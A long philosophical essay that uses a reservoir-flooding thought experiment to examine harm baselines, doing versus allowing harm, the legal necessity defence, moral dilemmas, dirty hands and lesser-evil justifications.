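The conclusion follows because premise 3 rules out four of the five plans and the operator has to carry out one of the five. The operator also needs very little information. Any score above zero rules out a plan, so the operator doesn't have to compare a 9 for livelihoods with an 8 for safety.

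### Reasons against everything else

The premises give reasons against the other plans but state no benefit of Channel, which is just the plan that remains. Somebody with a free evening could go to a concert, which costs money, go for a run, which would be cold and wet, or sit and look at the wall. If they don't mind being bored, only looking at the wall demotes nothing they value, so the same argument recommends it, even though it seems to have nothing else in its favour.

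Two other common reasons for choosing an option, that it promotes a value and that it does the least harm, work differently.

| Reason for the choice | What it relies on | If another harmless option turns up | If the option does slight harm after all |
|---|---|---|---|
| It promotes a value | Its effect on that value | Still holds | Still holds |
| It does the least harm | A way of comparing harms | Holds, perhaps as a tie | Holds if the others do more |
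| It is the only harmless one | A complete list and a fixed baseline | Fails | Fails |

Saying that an action promotes a value gives a positive reason for it but seldom settles the choice, because several options may promote the same value. Saying that it does the least harm can settle the choice, but often only after someone has found a way to compare harms to different values. The elimination argument settles the choice without such a comparison, but it is easy to refute.

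Suppose a landslide blocks the channel. Every remaining plan now demotes a value, so the operator can't avoid demoting one and premise 3 no longer applies. The argument therefore doesn't support Release, Hold or Split, even if one of them does much less harm than the others. Strengthening premise 3 to "never demote a value" doesn't help, because it rules out all four plans, including Hold, which is what happens if the operator refuses to choose.

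The argument can fail even while the channel stays open. If the channel leaks slightly and scores (0.1, 0), with safety written first, no option is harmless. Channel still dominates every other plan, so the operator should still use it. The reason to use it is therefore that it does the least harm, which is true whether or not it leaks, rather than that its score is exactly zero.

### Testing the list

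If the operator has overlooked the disused quarry, and it can also take the whole flood without harming anyone, Premise 1 is false because Channel is not the only harmless option. The argument can still rule out the four harmful plans, but if somebody who lives beside the channel asks why the operator didn't use the quarry, the operator can't truthfully answer that everything else was harmful.

Strictly speaking, there is almost never only one harmless option. Opening the channel at two o'clock and opening it at five past two are different actions, and both may be harmless. This is a small problem, because the operator can treat them as one plan and choose the details on other grounds. But somebody has to decide which differences matter, because the official who started Late split hours late for no reason might have called the delay a detail too.

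The list of values has to be complete as well. Harming a single value makes an option harmful, so showing that an option is harmless requires checking it against everything the agent cares about. The marsh may have no people in it but many nesting birds. If the operator cares about the birds for their own sake, Channel demotes a value and can't be justified as the only harmless option, although it may still be by far the best plan.

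### A harmless option can waste a large benefit

Premise 3, which sounds like common sense, implies that no benefit can make up for a harm when a harmless option is available. Suppose the farmers have empty irrigation ponds. Filling them with floodwater would make a few cellars damp (0.5 on safety) and provide water for years (−6 on livelihoods). The elimination argument selects Channel, which scores (0, 0) and sends all that water to the marsh. A weighted sum favours the ponds unless a point of safety counts at least twelve times as much as a point of livelihoods.

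A defender could reply that avoiding harm matters more than providing benefits. *The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) takes such a principle from the philosopher Shelly Kagan and calls it the Harm Benefit Asymmetry. It holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons for benefiting people, even when the harm and benefit are equal in size. The paper illustrates this with a case by Philippa Foot. You are driving to rescue five people from the incoming tide, and a walker is blocking the only path that will get you there in time. Most people think you must stop rather than run over the walker, even though more people would die.

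This shows that harms can count for more than equal benefits, but premise 3 requires the much stronger claim that any harm outweighs every benefit. Although it is reasonable to refuse to run over the walker, it is unreasonable to refuse to fill the ponds because some cellars would get damp, at least if the householders can claim for a dehumidifier.

### Measuring from what happens if nobody acts

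Premise 2 depends on the baseline for measuring harm. If we remove the channel again and measure harm against what happens when the operator does nothing, the baseline is Hold, because the gates are shut.

| Option | Harm to safety | Harm to livelihoods |
|---|---|---|
| Release | −7 | 8 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |
| Split | −2 | 5 |
| Late split | −1 | 6 |

Every plan except Hold now demotes livelihoods. Hold is the only harmless option, so the elimination argument works again and justifies leaving the gates shut, even though Hold puts the residents in the greatest danger. Changing the baseline never changes which option has the lowest weighted sum, but here it has given Hold a complete justification, which it did not have before.

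The result also depends on how the gates are wired. If they open by themselves in a flood unless the operator stops them, doing nothing is the same as Release. Release then scores (0, 0), Hold scores (7, −8) and Split scores (5, −3), so Release becomes the only harmless option, even though the people, the water and the four outcomes have not changed. As with minimax, any undominated option can win this way if it is the baseline and no other option has the same scores.

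If the channel is available again, Channel scores (−8, −1) measured from Hold, so it improves both values and harms neither. Hold also harms neither, so harmlessness gives the operator no reason to choose one over the other. An operator who considered only harmlessness could leave the gates shut and let the town flood, even though the channel would have saved everyone.

### What counts as harming someone

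Whether Hold is harmless depends partly on what harm is. Many accounts compare how a person fares after an act with how they fare in a baseline case. Immerman examines several candidates for this baseline in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*.

The simplest baseline is how the person was doing before the act. Immerman's counterexample is a patient with a worsening disease whose doctor gives a treatment that slows the decline. The patient still ends up worse off than before, so on this account the treatment did harm, though it plainly helped. The comparison mixes the effects of the treatment with those of the disease. Using the original reservoir table to decide whether the operator harmed people would be the same mistake, because the table includes damage that the rain would have done anyway.

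Counting only the changes that the act causes doesn't solve the problem. If you push somebody out of the path of a car and they skin a knee, you have made them worse off than they were a moment earlier, but you have saved their life. *What it means for an event to harm* nevertheless defends a causal account that uses a historical baseline.

On the most popular account, by contrast, to harm someone is to make them worse off than they would have been if the agent hadn't performed the act. This gives the right answer about the doctor and the push, but it has trouble with an example about the basketball coach Bobby Knight. Thanks to anger management classes, Knight only chokes a philosopher called Phil, whom he would otherwise have dismembered. Phil is better off than he would otherwise have been, so the account implies that the choking didn't harm him. Similarly, an operator who chooses Late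 split out of laziness could tell the farmers that they were lucky, because the operator would otherwise have chosen Release.

The same account also seems to find harm where there is none. In *Harm*, Nathan Hanna discusses a case by Ben Bradley in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then keeps them for himself. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman doesn't seem to have harmed him. There are at least three responses:

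- *Harming as making worse off* counts an event as a harm only if it makes a person badly off, and not if it merely allows them to be.
- *Harming by Failing to Benefit* (2017) accepts that cases like Robin's are harms and calls them "preventive" harms.
- *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* compares an act only with the alternatives that are relevant in the situation.

These responses matter for an operator who would have opened the gates but decides at the last minute to leave them shut. The residents end up seven points worse off than they would have been. Hold harms them if failing to protect somebody can be a preventive harm. If only making people worse off counts as harm, Hold may be harmless, provided that leaving the gates shut merely allows the flood to reach the town.

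In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman instead favours comparing an action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing to the person. Knight harmed Phil because Phil would have been better off if Knight had left him alone. In a second example, someone says kind words to a sad friend. Otherwise, the speaker would have taken her out for a meal, which would have cheered her up even more. The popular account absurdly implies that the kind words harmed her, while comparing them with doing nothing correctly implies that they didn't.

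This baseline made Hold the only harmless option. It works well for Phil and the sad friend, because in both cases somebody acts and the question is whether the act did harm. It is much less useful for deciding whether to act. If doing nothing is the baseline, doing nothing can't be worse than the baseline, however many houses flood. The zero for Hold in the second table therefore comes from the choice of baseline and doesn't show how the residents fare. Immerman treats failures to act as a separate issue, which seems wise.

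Immerman also argues that a good baseline should be neutral, meaning the agent neither helps nor harms the person in it. Leaving a stranger in peace is a good example, but leaving the gates alone is less convincing when the agent's job is to work them. A rival approach uses the moral minimum as the baseline, in which the agent fulfils every obligation and does nothing more. If the operator has a duty to protect the town, the moral minimum isn't Hold, and choosing Hold could harm the residents after all. But then the operator has to know the obligations before working out which options are harmless, so harmlessness can't be the reason to think the operator ought to leave the gates shut.

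### Doing harm and allowing it

The best case for giving inaction a special standing is that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same harm to happen. This argument doesn't depend on calling inaction harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes several defences of the argument, of which Warren Quinn's is probably the strongest.

Quinn argues that your body is yours only if your right not to be injured sometimes defeats the greater needs of others. If other people could rightly injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you stood to lose, your own wishes would make no difference, and your body would in effect belong to the community. Fiona Woollard extends this argument to belongings. She thinks that people need protection against others harming what is theirs, and also permission not to use what is theirs to prevent harm to others.

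The farmers can use this argument. Opening the gates floods fields they own for somebody else's benefit. If the operator may do that whenever it reduces total harm, the farmers' ownership stops protecting them once the town needs their land.

It is a good argument, but it makes Release harder to justify without making Hold harmless. Suppose harm that the operator does counts twice as much as harm the operator allows. Compared with Hold, Release does 8 points of harm to livelihoods and prevents 7 points of harm to safety. With weight w on safety, Release is better if

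7w > 2 × 8(1 − w)

which means that w must be above 16/23, or about 0.70, instead of 8/15. The mayor and the engineers, who could previously agree to open the gates without settling on a weight, would now have to narrow their ranges first. But a high enough weight on safety still favours Release. The elimination argument has the same effect as multiplying the harm to the farmers by an unlimited amount, and Quinn's argument doesn't support that.

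The trolley cases also suggest a limit. A trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can turn it onto a track where it will kill one. Many people think the bystander may turn it, although that means killing one person instead of letting five die. Judith Jarvis Thomson, who introduced the bystander, later changed her mind and argued that turning the trolley is wrong. Frances Kamm accepts that people still distinguish between doing and allowing here. On her view, if there were five people on each track, the bystander would have to leave the trolley alone. Release similarly redirects an existing threat, so the operator would need a real gain to justify it on this view.

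Other philosophers deny that the distinction between doing and allowing harm matters in itself. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who goes in to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. Quinn answers that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify. He points out that the police need less justification than other people to enter your home, but an unjustified police break-in is no better than anyone else's.

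Even if Quinn is right, Hold may not count as merely allowing harm. An actor who doesn't turn up spoils the performance rather than just allowing someone else to spoil it. Jonathan Bennett imagines a person who finds himself sitting on somebody's chest. She will suffocate if he stays still, and staying still seems to be a way of killing her. Quinn describes a passenger who could stop a train before it hits someone, but lets it run on so that he can reach his destination. Quinn thinks the passenger kills that person, because the train keeps going on his behalf. An operator who leaves the gates shut to keep the fields dry is in a rather similar position.

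MacAskill and Mogensen raise a further problem for anyone who gives inaction a special moral status. Driving to the supermarket slightly delays other people, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children are born. Over the centuries, some of the resulting people will cause fatal accidents and others will prevent them. If reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons for doing good, the lives saved don't make up for the lives lost. Staying at home also affects who lives and dies, but a person who stays home only allows the resulting harms. So everyone should apparently do as little as possible. They regard this conclusion as absurd and think the best way to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to benefit people in the far future.

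In *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), Charlotte Unruh looks for a less demanding answer by considering behaviour that doesn't raise anyone's risk of harm in advance. This approach seems promising for the shopper, who has no reason to think the trip is more dangerous to any distant person than staying at home. The constraint would still apply to the operator, because opening the gates makes harm to the farmers certain.

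### Evidence on omission bias

People tend to judge harm through inaction less harshly than harm through action, which psychologists call omission bias. In a preregistered meta-analysis, *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average difference was 0.45 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.77).

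Suppose one group rates a harmful action, another rates the same harm caused by inaction, and both sets of ratings follow bell curves with the same spread. With an effect of this size, a random rating from the first group would be harsher than one from the second about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The ends of the interval correspond to about 54% and 71%, so the true effect could be anything from barely noticeable to fairly large.

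Tests for publication bias, which arises when journals prefer striking results, were mixed but gave some sign of it. Yeung's *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an earlier abstract for the project, reported a much larger effect (0.80) from the same number of samples and articles. The estimate therefore seems to depend quite heavily on how the researchers do the analysis.

The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions. This should worry the residents, because if people blame an operator more for flooding the fields than for letting the town flood, an operator who wants to avoid blame has a reason to choose Hold regardless of which plan is better.

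These results don't show that people are wrong to judge actions more harshly. Calling the tendency a "bias" assumes they are wrong, and Quinn would say they are responding to a real difference between rights. A better reason to doubt such judgements is that they can change with the wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for treating a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the first plan would certainly save 200 and the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% preferred the first. Only 22% preferred it in another group, which was told that 400 people would die under that plan, although the outcome is the same. The second wording changed the baseline from everyone dying to everyone living.

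Framing also affects moral judgements more generally. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations when different people saw different wordings. Allowing for publication bias reduced this to 0.22. People may therefore respond differently to an official who says that Hold "spares the farms" than to one who says that it "floods the town", even if they know that it does both.

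Kamm replies that the distinction between doing and allowing doesn't depend on how people describe losses. In her example, a driver is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of poisonous snakes arrives, and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a healthy person in the road. Everyone involved stands to lose the life they now have, yet running the person over still seems wrong. She also thinks there is normally a correct baseline for separating doing from allowing, which is what would happen if the agent didn't intervene. Even if she is right, the correct baseline for identifying who did the harm doesn't have to be the correct one for deciding which outcome is worse.

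### Necessity in criminal law

Courts have long experience of people who claim that they had no choice. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Latimer* (2001) sets out three tests for the defence of necessity, which can excuse someone who broke the law to escape a worse situation:

1. The accused faced imminent peril.
2. The accused had no reasonable legal alternative.
3. The harm inflicted was in proportion to the harm avoided.

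The first test requires the peril to be imminent and virtually certain, and the accused can't rely on a peril they clearly should have foreseen and avoided. Under the second, the court considers the alternatives realistically, so the act need not have been the last resort imaginable. The third test, proportionality, requires the harm avoided to be at least comparable in gravity to the harm inflicted. The court judges the first two tests by what the accused honestly and reasonably believed, given their circumstances, and proportionality by a purely objective standard.

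Robert Latimer killed his twelve-year-old daughter Tracy, who had severe cerebral palsy and was thought to be in a great deal of pain. Doctors wanted to operate again, which he saw as mutilation. The court held that his defence failed all three tests so clearly that the jury did not need to consider it. Neither Tracy's condition nor the operation threatened her life imminently. Killing her was far more serious than the pain he wanted to prevent. He also had the legal alternative of struggling on, perhaps with a feeding tube that would have allowed stronger pain relief, or with help from a group home.

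This alternative defeated his defence because it was reasonable and legal. The court didn't claim that it was harmless, and accepted that he may have found the prospect unbearably sad. Tracy would also have gone on suffering to some extent. The elimination argument would have ruled out this alternative along with the rest because it involved some harm.

The Model Penal Code, a template for many American criminal statutes, contains a similar "choice of evils" rule. The encyclopedia article *Justification* quotes the rule, under which conduct that a person believes necessary to avoid an evil is justifiable if that evil is greater than the one the broken law was meant to prevent. The rule doesn't apply if the law already deals with the situation or plainly excludes the defence, and it limits the defence for people who recklessly or negligently brought about the choice. The Hawaii State Legislature's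 *Choice of evils* uses almost the same words but adds that the harm must be imminent. According to Carolina Academic Press' *Understanding Criminal Law* (2022), the judge or jury decides which harm is the lesser one, so the accused's own belief that they chose the lesser harm isn't enough.

The Code is less influential on this point than its reputation suggests. Hoffheimer, in *Codifying Necessity*, finds that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any form of the necessity defence, and that the states that have enacted one restrict it heavily. Where the defence exists, it does not require the defendant's act to have been harmless. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong lists the prospect of more than one harm as the first element of the defence.

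Suppose that flooding farmland is a crime, and the operator opens the gates just before the dam overflows. If a court gave the two values equal weight, Release would inflict 4 points of weighted harm on the farmers compared with Hold, and spare the town 3.5. A Canadian court might call those harms comparable, but the operator would fail the Code's rule, which requires the harm avoided to be greater than the harm inflicted. With a weight of 0.7 on safety, the harm avoided would be 4.9 and the harm inflicted only 2.4, so Release would pass both tests.

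The prosecutor could still ask about the quarry. If the operator knew about it, had permission to use it and could have done so in time, the Canadian defence fails because there was a legal alternative, even if the water would have ruined a few gardens on the way. If the operator reasonably believed that the quarry was full, the defence could survive, even though the claim that nothing else was possible was false.

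## Whether the least bad action is right or only less wrong

Suppose a court acquits the operator, and even the farmers agree to a weight of 0.7 on safety, which makes Release the least bad of the four plans. The farmers could still complain that the operator wronged them. One answer is that Release was permissible, because nobody does wrong by taking the least bad option. On the rival view, the operator ought to have opened the gates and also did wrong by opening them.

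The rival view sounds like a contradiction, and a ruined harvest alone gives it little support. It is more plausible if the operator has promised the farmers dry fields, because the flood then means the operator cannot both keep that promise and fulfil the duty to protect the town.

### Can two duties conflict?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* presents the standard argument that no one can be in this position. Write O for "ought to", C for "can", A for protecting the town and B for keeping the fields dry:

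1. OA
2. OB
3. Not C(A and B)
4. If OA and OB, then O(A and B)
5. If O(A and B), then C(A and B)

Premises 1, 2 and 4 imply that the operator ought to do both. Premise 5 then implies that the operator can do both, which contradicts premise 3. Premise 4 is an instance of the agglomeration principle, and premise 5 is an instance of "ought implies can". The flood makes premise 3 true, so at least one of the other premises must be false.

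| Rejected premise | Who rejects it | What this implies about the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Earl Conee, Michael Zimmerman | One duty gave way, or the only duty was to fulfil one or the other |
| 4 | Bernard Williams, Bas van Fraassen | The operator had each duty, but no duty to fulfil both |
| 5 | E. J. Lemmon, Roger Trigg | The operator had a duty to do both and couldn't |

Rejecting premise 4 outright blocks some inferences we want to make. For example, if the operator ought to warn the mayor and ought to close the riverside road, it should follow that the operator ought to do both. In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen considers Williams's solution too crude because it gives up every use of the principle. He lets duties combine only when the result is consistent with "ought implies can", so the operator must both warn the mayor and close the road but needn't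 do the impossible. This gets both cases right, but it would be more convincing if the restriction had some justification besides making room for dilemmas.

Premise 5 is open to doubt even outside dilemmas. Someone who gambles away the money they needed to repay a debt still seems to have a duty to repay it. But a defender of the premise can reply that the gambler still owes the money, even if it is no longer true that they ought to hand it over today.

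A different argument reaches a contradiction without premise 4 or 5. It assumes that no action is both required and forbidden, and that if doing a required thing brings about something else, that is required too. Keeping the fields dry means not opening the gates, so opening them is forbidden. But protecting the town means opening them, so opening them is also required, which contradicts the first assumption. According to the encyclopedia's article, this is the better argument because its assumptions have a stronger claim to be true by definition. People who believe in dilemmas commonly reject the second assumption.

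Ruth Marcus pointed out that rules can conflict in practice without being inconsistent. On her definition, a set of rules is consistent if there is a possible world in which people can obey all of them in all circumstances. In a valley with a diversion channel, the operator could both protect the town and keep the promise. This answers the charge that the rules are inconsistent, but it does not help an operator whose valley has no channel.

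Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist usually say that one duty overrides the other. The hardest case for them comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp makes Sophie choose which of her two children will be killed, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. She has the same duty to protect each child, and a duty can't override itself. Those who deny dilemmas answer that she has a single duty, to save one child or the other. That answer seems right for a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people. Some philosophers find it less convincing when morality forbids every option, as it surely forbids handing over a child.

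### Guilt, regret and what the agent still owes

Williams and Marcus also argued that moral dilemmas exist by pointing to how people feel after acting. Williams discussed Agamemnon, who in Aeschylus's play sacrifices his daughter so that the Greek fleet can sail to Troy. Fives (2024) explains that Williams was answering two objections to the play. One is that a man who acted from necessity can't also be responsible. The other is that Agamemnon can't face a real conflict in which he does wrong and is left with regret whatever he chooses. Williams thought both came from mistaken ideas typical of modern moral philosophy.

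Applied to Sophie, the argument is:

1. Whichever child she saves, it will be appropriate for her to feel guilt.
2. Guilt is appropriate only if a person has done wrong.
3. Therefore she does wrong whichever child she saves.

McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, and Conee objected that Premise 1 may already assume the conclusion. Everybody agrees that Sophie should feel terrible, but regret can be as painful as guilt and doesn't involve a belief that one has done wrong. An army medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain intensely and still be right to think she did nothing wrong. Calling Sophie's feeling guilt assumes that she did wrong. Greenspan (1983) takes another case from Marcus, in which a doctor has two patients who need him equally and time to save only one. Marcus thinks the doctor ought to save each of them,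 but if he works hard to save one, many people would hesitate to tell him that he should feel guilty about the other.

Premise 2 is also doubtful. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, a careful driver called Bill kills a boy whose sledge slides under the car. Bill isn't at fault, but most people understand why he feels guilty, and would find it chilling if he calmly said he owed the parents nothing.

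Apologies and compensation, which supporters of Williams and Marcus can point to instead of feelings, can also be fitting after a right act. W. D. Ross thought that someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need acts rightly but should still make it up to the promisee. Simon Blackburn adds that a coach who rightly picks Agnes over Belinda for the team may still encourage Belinda and give her some tips, simply out of decency.

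These replies defeat the argument as a proof that dilemmas exist, but a right act can still leave a moral remainder, which is something the agent owes or rightly regrets after choosing the best option. Belinda has no complaint if the coach goes straight home, but the person who received the promise does have one if nobody makes it up to them. The farmers are in the same position as that person. They had a claim to dry fields, and although the operator was right not to meet it, they can now demand an explanation and probably payment.

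Whether to call the act "wrong" as well depends on what the word implies. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, says a genuine dilemma is a situation in which anything the agent does properly grounds blame or guilt. He notes that the less "wrong" implies, the less it matters whether dilemmas exist. If the farmers mean only that the operator failed to meet their claim, the operator can agree. If they mean that the operator deserves blame for opening the gates, they have to explain what a blameless person would have done instead.

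### Dirty hands

Some philosophers think a politician who chooses the least bad action does deserve something like blame. In *Political Action*, Walzer (1973) calls this the problem of "dirty hands", a phrase he took from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In the milder of his two cases, a good candidate can win an important election only by promising school construction contracts to a dishonest ward boss. In the other, a newly elected leader who has always condemned torture orders the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where several bombs are about to explode. Walzer thinks each politician may be doing the best thing in the circumstances and still be guilty of a moral wrong. He wants the candidate to make the deal, but also to know that it is wrong.

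Dirty hands are slightly different from a dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* explains that in a dilemma neither option has decisive moral support, while a leader with dirty hands has done what was necessary. Walzer's claim is harder to accept because the leader, unlike Sophie, had a clearly better option.

Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much good they do, can try to explain why the leader feels guilty without agreeing that he did wrong. They can say that a rule against torture prevents more harm if people feel guilty whenever they break it. Walzer replies that people who accept this explanation will tend to stop feeling guilty, because they will believe that their guilt is merely useful and that they have done nothing wrong.

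Walzer illustrates the difference with a firing squad in which some of the rifles contain blanks, so that nobody knows who fired a fatal shot. If the execution is justified, the blanks are a kindness to innocent men who would otherwise feel like killers. But one of the men might believe the prisoner is innocent and take part anyway for some overriding political reason. If he takes comfort in the chance that he fired a blank, Walzer says, he can't have seriously believed the prisoner was innocent.

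Kai Nielsen objected that feeling guilty isn't the same as being guilty. He argued that when every option is evil, a person should choose the lesser evil, and may feel dreadful about it without having done wrong. The firing squad example doesn't answer this objection. It shows that a sincere person will feel guilty if he believes he did wrong, but his overriding reason for taking part might make that belief mistaken.

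Walzer also thinks that the leader should accept a penalty, after which his hands will be more or less clean. This seems unfair to a leader who did what he had to, and even more unfair if the citizens wanted him to do it and then punish only him. Walzer later limited dirty hands to cases where a whole community's survival is threatened, which would exclude the ward boss and almost certainly the reservoir.

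A more useful suggestion in the encyclopedia's article is that anyone who pleads necessity should try to change the circumstances that made the act necessary. An operator who floods the fields this year and never asks for a diversion channel has a weaker excuse for flooding them again. This duty makes sense whether or not Release was wrong.

### Whether a weighted sum can record what is owed

Some critics say utilitarian ethics treats moral conflict as arithmetic. Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering* reports Stephen de Wijze's criticism of theories that treat conflicts as mathematical puzzles with "a solution without remainder". With a weight of 0.7 on safety, Release totals 3.4. A plan that did 3.4 points of harm to each value would have the same total, though it wouldn't ruin anybody. Release's total doesn't show that one group bore most of the harm.

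The separate terms of the sum show more than the total does. Release's 3.4 consists of 0.7 for safety and 2.7 for livelihoods, so anyone who keeps the terms can see who suffered. The terms can also represent the distinction between outweighing a consideration and cancelling it, which Kahn (2011) draws in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*. If the farmers free the operator from the promise, it is cancelled and its term should disappear, but if the town's safety outweighs the promise, the term stays in the sum on the losing side.

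But a harm score doesn't by itself show what is owed, because it depends on the baseline. The livelihoods score for Release is 9 measured from the state before the flood, 8 measured from Hold, and 0 measured from a baseline in which the gates open by themselves. The same plan has the best total in each case, but the amount owed to the farmers would change if their compensation depended on the score.

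Choosing by the sum can also send compensation to the wrong people. Suppose the operator has a relief fund that could reduce harm to livelihoods by 2 points for the flooded farmers, or by 3 points for farmers in the next valley who lost their crops to hail. If the two groups count equally, the money goes to the next valley. The flooded farmers will say that the operator broke a promise to them and owes the next valley nothing. Adding a column for repairing the harm one has done could reverse the result, but somebody has to recognise the debt before adding the column. Walzer mentions Robert Nozick's more direct idea that breaking a rule for good reasons may leave a duty to make reparations.

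### Duties for people who are going to do wrong

So far the operator has had no better plan. Now suppose the diversion channel exists and using it would harm nobody, but the operator refuses because of a grudge against the engineer who built it. The advice "if you won't use the channel, at least choose Release" is sensible. The operator might then tell the farmers that Release was the right thing to do.

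James Forrester's gentle-murder puzzle shows how tempting this mistake is, even in formal logic. Robinson (2010), in *Reply to "Forrester's Paradox"*, describes the two rules it starts from as apparently innocuous. The derivation below follows *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic* (2023), without the symbols:

1. A man ought not to murder his neighbour.
2. If he murders his neighbour, he ought to do it gently.
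3. He murders his neighbour.
4. So he ought to murder his neighbour gently.
5. Anyone who murders gently murders.
6. So he ought to murder his neighbour.

The conclusion contradicts the first rule if nothing is both required and forbidden. Logicians call rules like the second one contrary-to-duty obligations. These have been difficult to express in standard logics of obligation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*.

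Forrester suggested that we might have to give up the principle behind step 6, that a duty to do one thing implies a duty to do whatever that thing involves. *Forrester's Paradox* (2010) replies that the puzzle isn't nearly deep enough to justify such a desperate conclusion. The stronger argument against moral dilemmas relied on a very similar principle, so it would be in doubt if this one failed. But the principle might fail only for duties that assume a wrong will be done, such as the duty to murder gently. The duty to protect the town doesn't assume this, so the puzzle may not help believers in dilemmas much.

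One can also stop at step 4. On this reading, the second rule only ranks ways of murdering, with gentle murder as the least bad. The fact that the man is going to murder doesn't give him a duty to murder gently, because he can still put the knife down. Similarly, Release is the least bad of the four plans that remain if we ignore the channel, but the operator has no right to ignore it.

The position changes if the better option really disappears. Smith (2022), in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, suggests that judgements about duty should specify both when the duty holds and when the act takes place. On Tuesday night, it can be true that a teacher ought to give students a list on Wednesday, but by Wednesday this can be false, perhaps because there is no longer a list to give. Similarly, if the operator sulks until a landslide blocks the channel, then at noon it is true that the operator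 ought to use the channel that afternoon, but at three o'clock the operator ought to choose Release. Opening the gates at three is right, judged as of that time, though the farmers can still blame the operator for what happened at noon.

### When the less bad option is the wrong one

In the cases above, the alternative to the lesser wrong was also wrong. Joe Horton's case of the collapsing building, which Slater adapted, is stranger because the alternative is permissible even though it leads to more harm. The rescuer may save nobody, or sacrifice both arms to save both children, but may not sacrifice both arms to save only one.

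These verdicts seem to imply that a rescuer who isn't going to save both children ought to save neither, since that is the only other permissible option. That would be terrible advice, because a rescuer already trying to save one child would have to abandon that child to follow it.

The case is a problem for the advice to choose the less bad of two options. Saving one child has a better outcome than saving nobody, so someone following the advice would save one. But in this case it is wrong to save one and permissible to save nobody. A person who always follows the advice will therefore sometimes do wrong when they could have avoided it by choosing the worse outcome.

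Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains why saving only one child is wrong. The rescuer may stay outside because she is entitled to keep her arms. Once she gives them up, no other interest of hers excuses her from saving the second child. Ranking the options by their outcomes leaves out the loss to her that makes it permissible to do nothing.

Horton's solution is that somebody willing to save one child ought to save both, and if they aren't going to save both, they ought to save one rather than none. This gives the right advice to the person running in. But it places a heavier duty on somebody willing to lose their arms for one child than on somebody who wouldn't consider it, which seems unfair to the braver person.

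*All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* avoids this by distinguishing permission from conditional permission. Saving one child is wrong, because the rescuer could save both with the same sacrifice. But if she isn't going to save both, she may save one or nobody. The paper therefore rejects the inference from "saving one is wrong" to "if you won't save both, save neither". This seems the better solution because it keeps the usual verdicts and doesn't excuse the rescuer for leaving the second child, just as advising a murderer to kill gently doesn't excuse the murder.

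Adding an option can thus make another option wrong. If the second child were out of reach, saving the first at the cost of both arms would be heroic. Adding an option can also make an otherwise wrong act permissible, as Graham (2023) discusses in *Is Contrastive Consent Necessary for Secondary Permissibility?*. For example, the operator normally may not tear down a farmer's barn to get timber for the dam. But if the operator is permitted to open the gates, which would destroy the same farmer's barn and fields, tearing down only the barn may be permissible, since it leaves the farmer better off than opening the gates would.

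### Whether the lesser evil is optional

If harming a few people to save many is justified, it may also be required. But most non-consequentialists think a bystander may turn a trolley away from five people and towards one, but doesn't have to. They also deny that saving more people always justifies the harm, since they would forbid a surgeon to kill one patient and use the organs to save five others. Kamm (2024) raises the same question about redirecting a flood from a large city towards a country town with few people in it. This might be permissible even if killing people in some other way to protect the city would be wrong.

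Helen Frowe argues in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018) that people must ordinarily act on such justifications when they have them. Her argument treats turning the trolley as a rescue:

1. A person must rescue others unless doing so costs the rescuer too much or violates a stronger duty.
2. Turning the trolley saves five people at little cost to the bystander.
3. If turning it is justified as the lesser evil, it doesn't violate a stronger duty.
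4. Therefore, if turning the trolley is justified, the bystander must turn it.

If this is right, an operator who is justified in flooding the fields has no right to choose Hold instead.

Lillehammer (2023), in *Must we turn the trolley?*, challenges the crucial premise of Frowe's argument and defends the usual view that turning the trolley is optional. *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options* (2023) also tries to defend that view. Premise 1 seems the easiest to resist. People accept a duty to rescue mainly because of cases such as throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer, where nobody else gets hurt. It doesn't obviously follow that they have a duty to rescue five people by killing a sixth. If the sixth person's right is outweighed rather than cancelled, it may still be reason enough for the bystander not to turn the trolley.

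Frowe could reply using the reservoir numbers, again assuming that harm the operator does counts twice as much as harm the operator allows. At a weight of 0.7 on safety, Release prevents 4.9 points of harm to the town and does 4.8 points to the farmers after doubling, so it is barely justified. The doubling already accounts for the farmers' rights, so arguing that those rights also allow the operator to choose Hold seems to count them twice.

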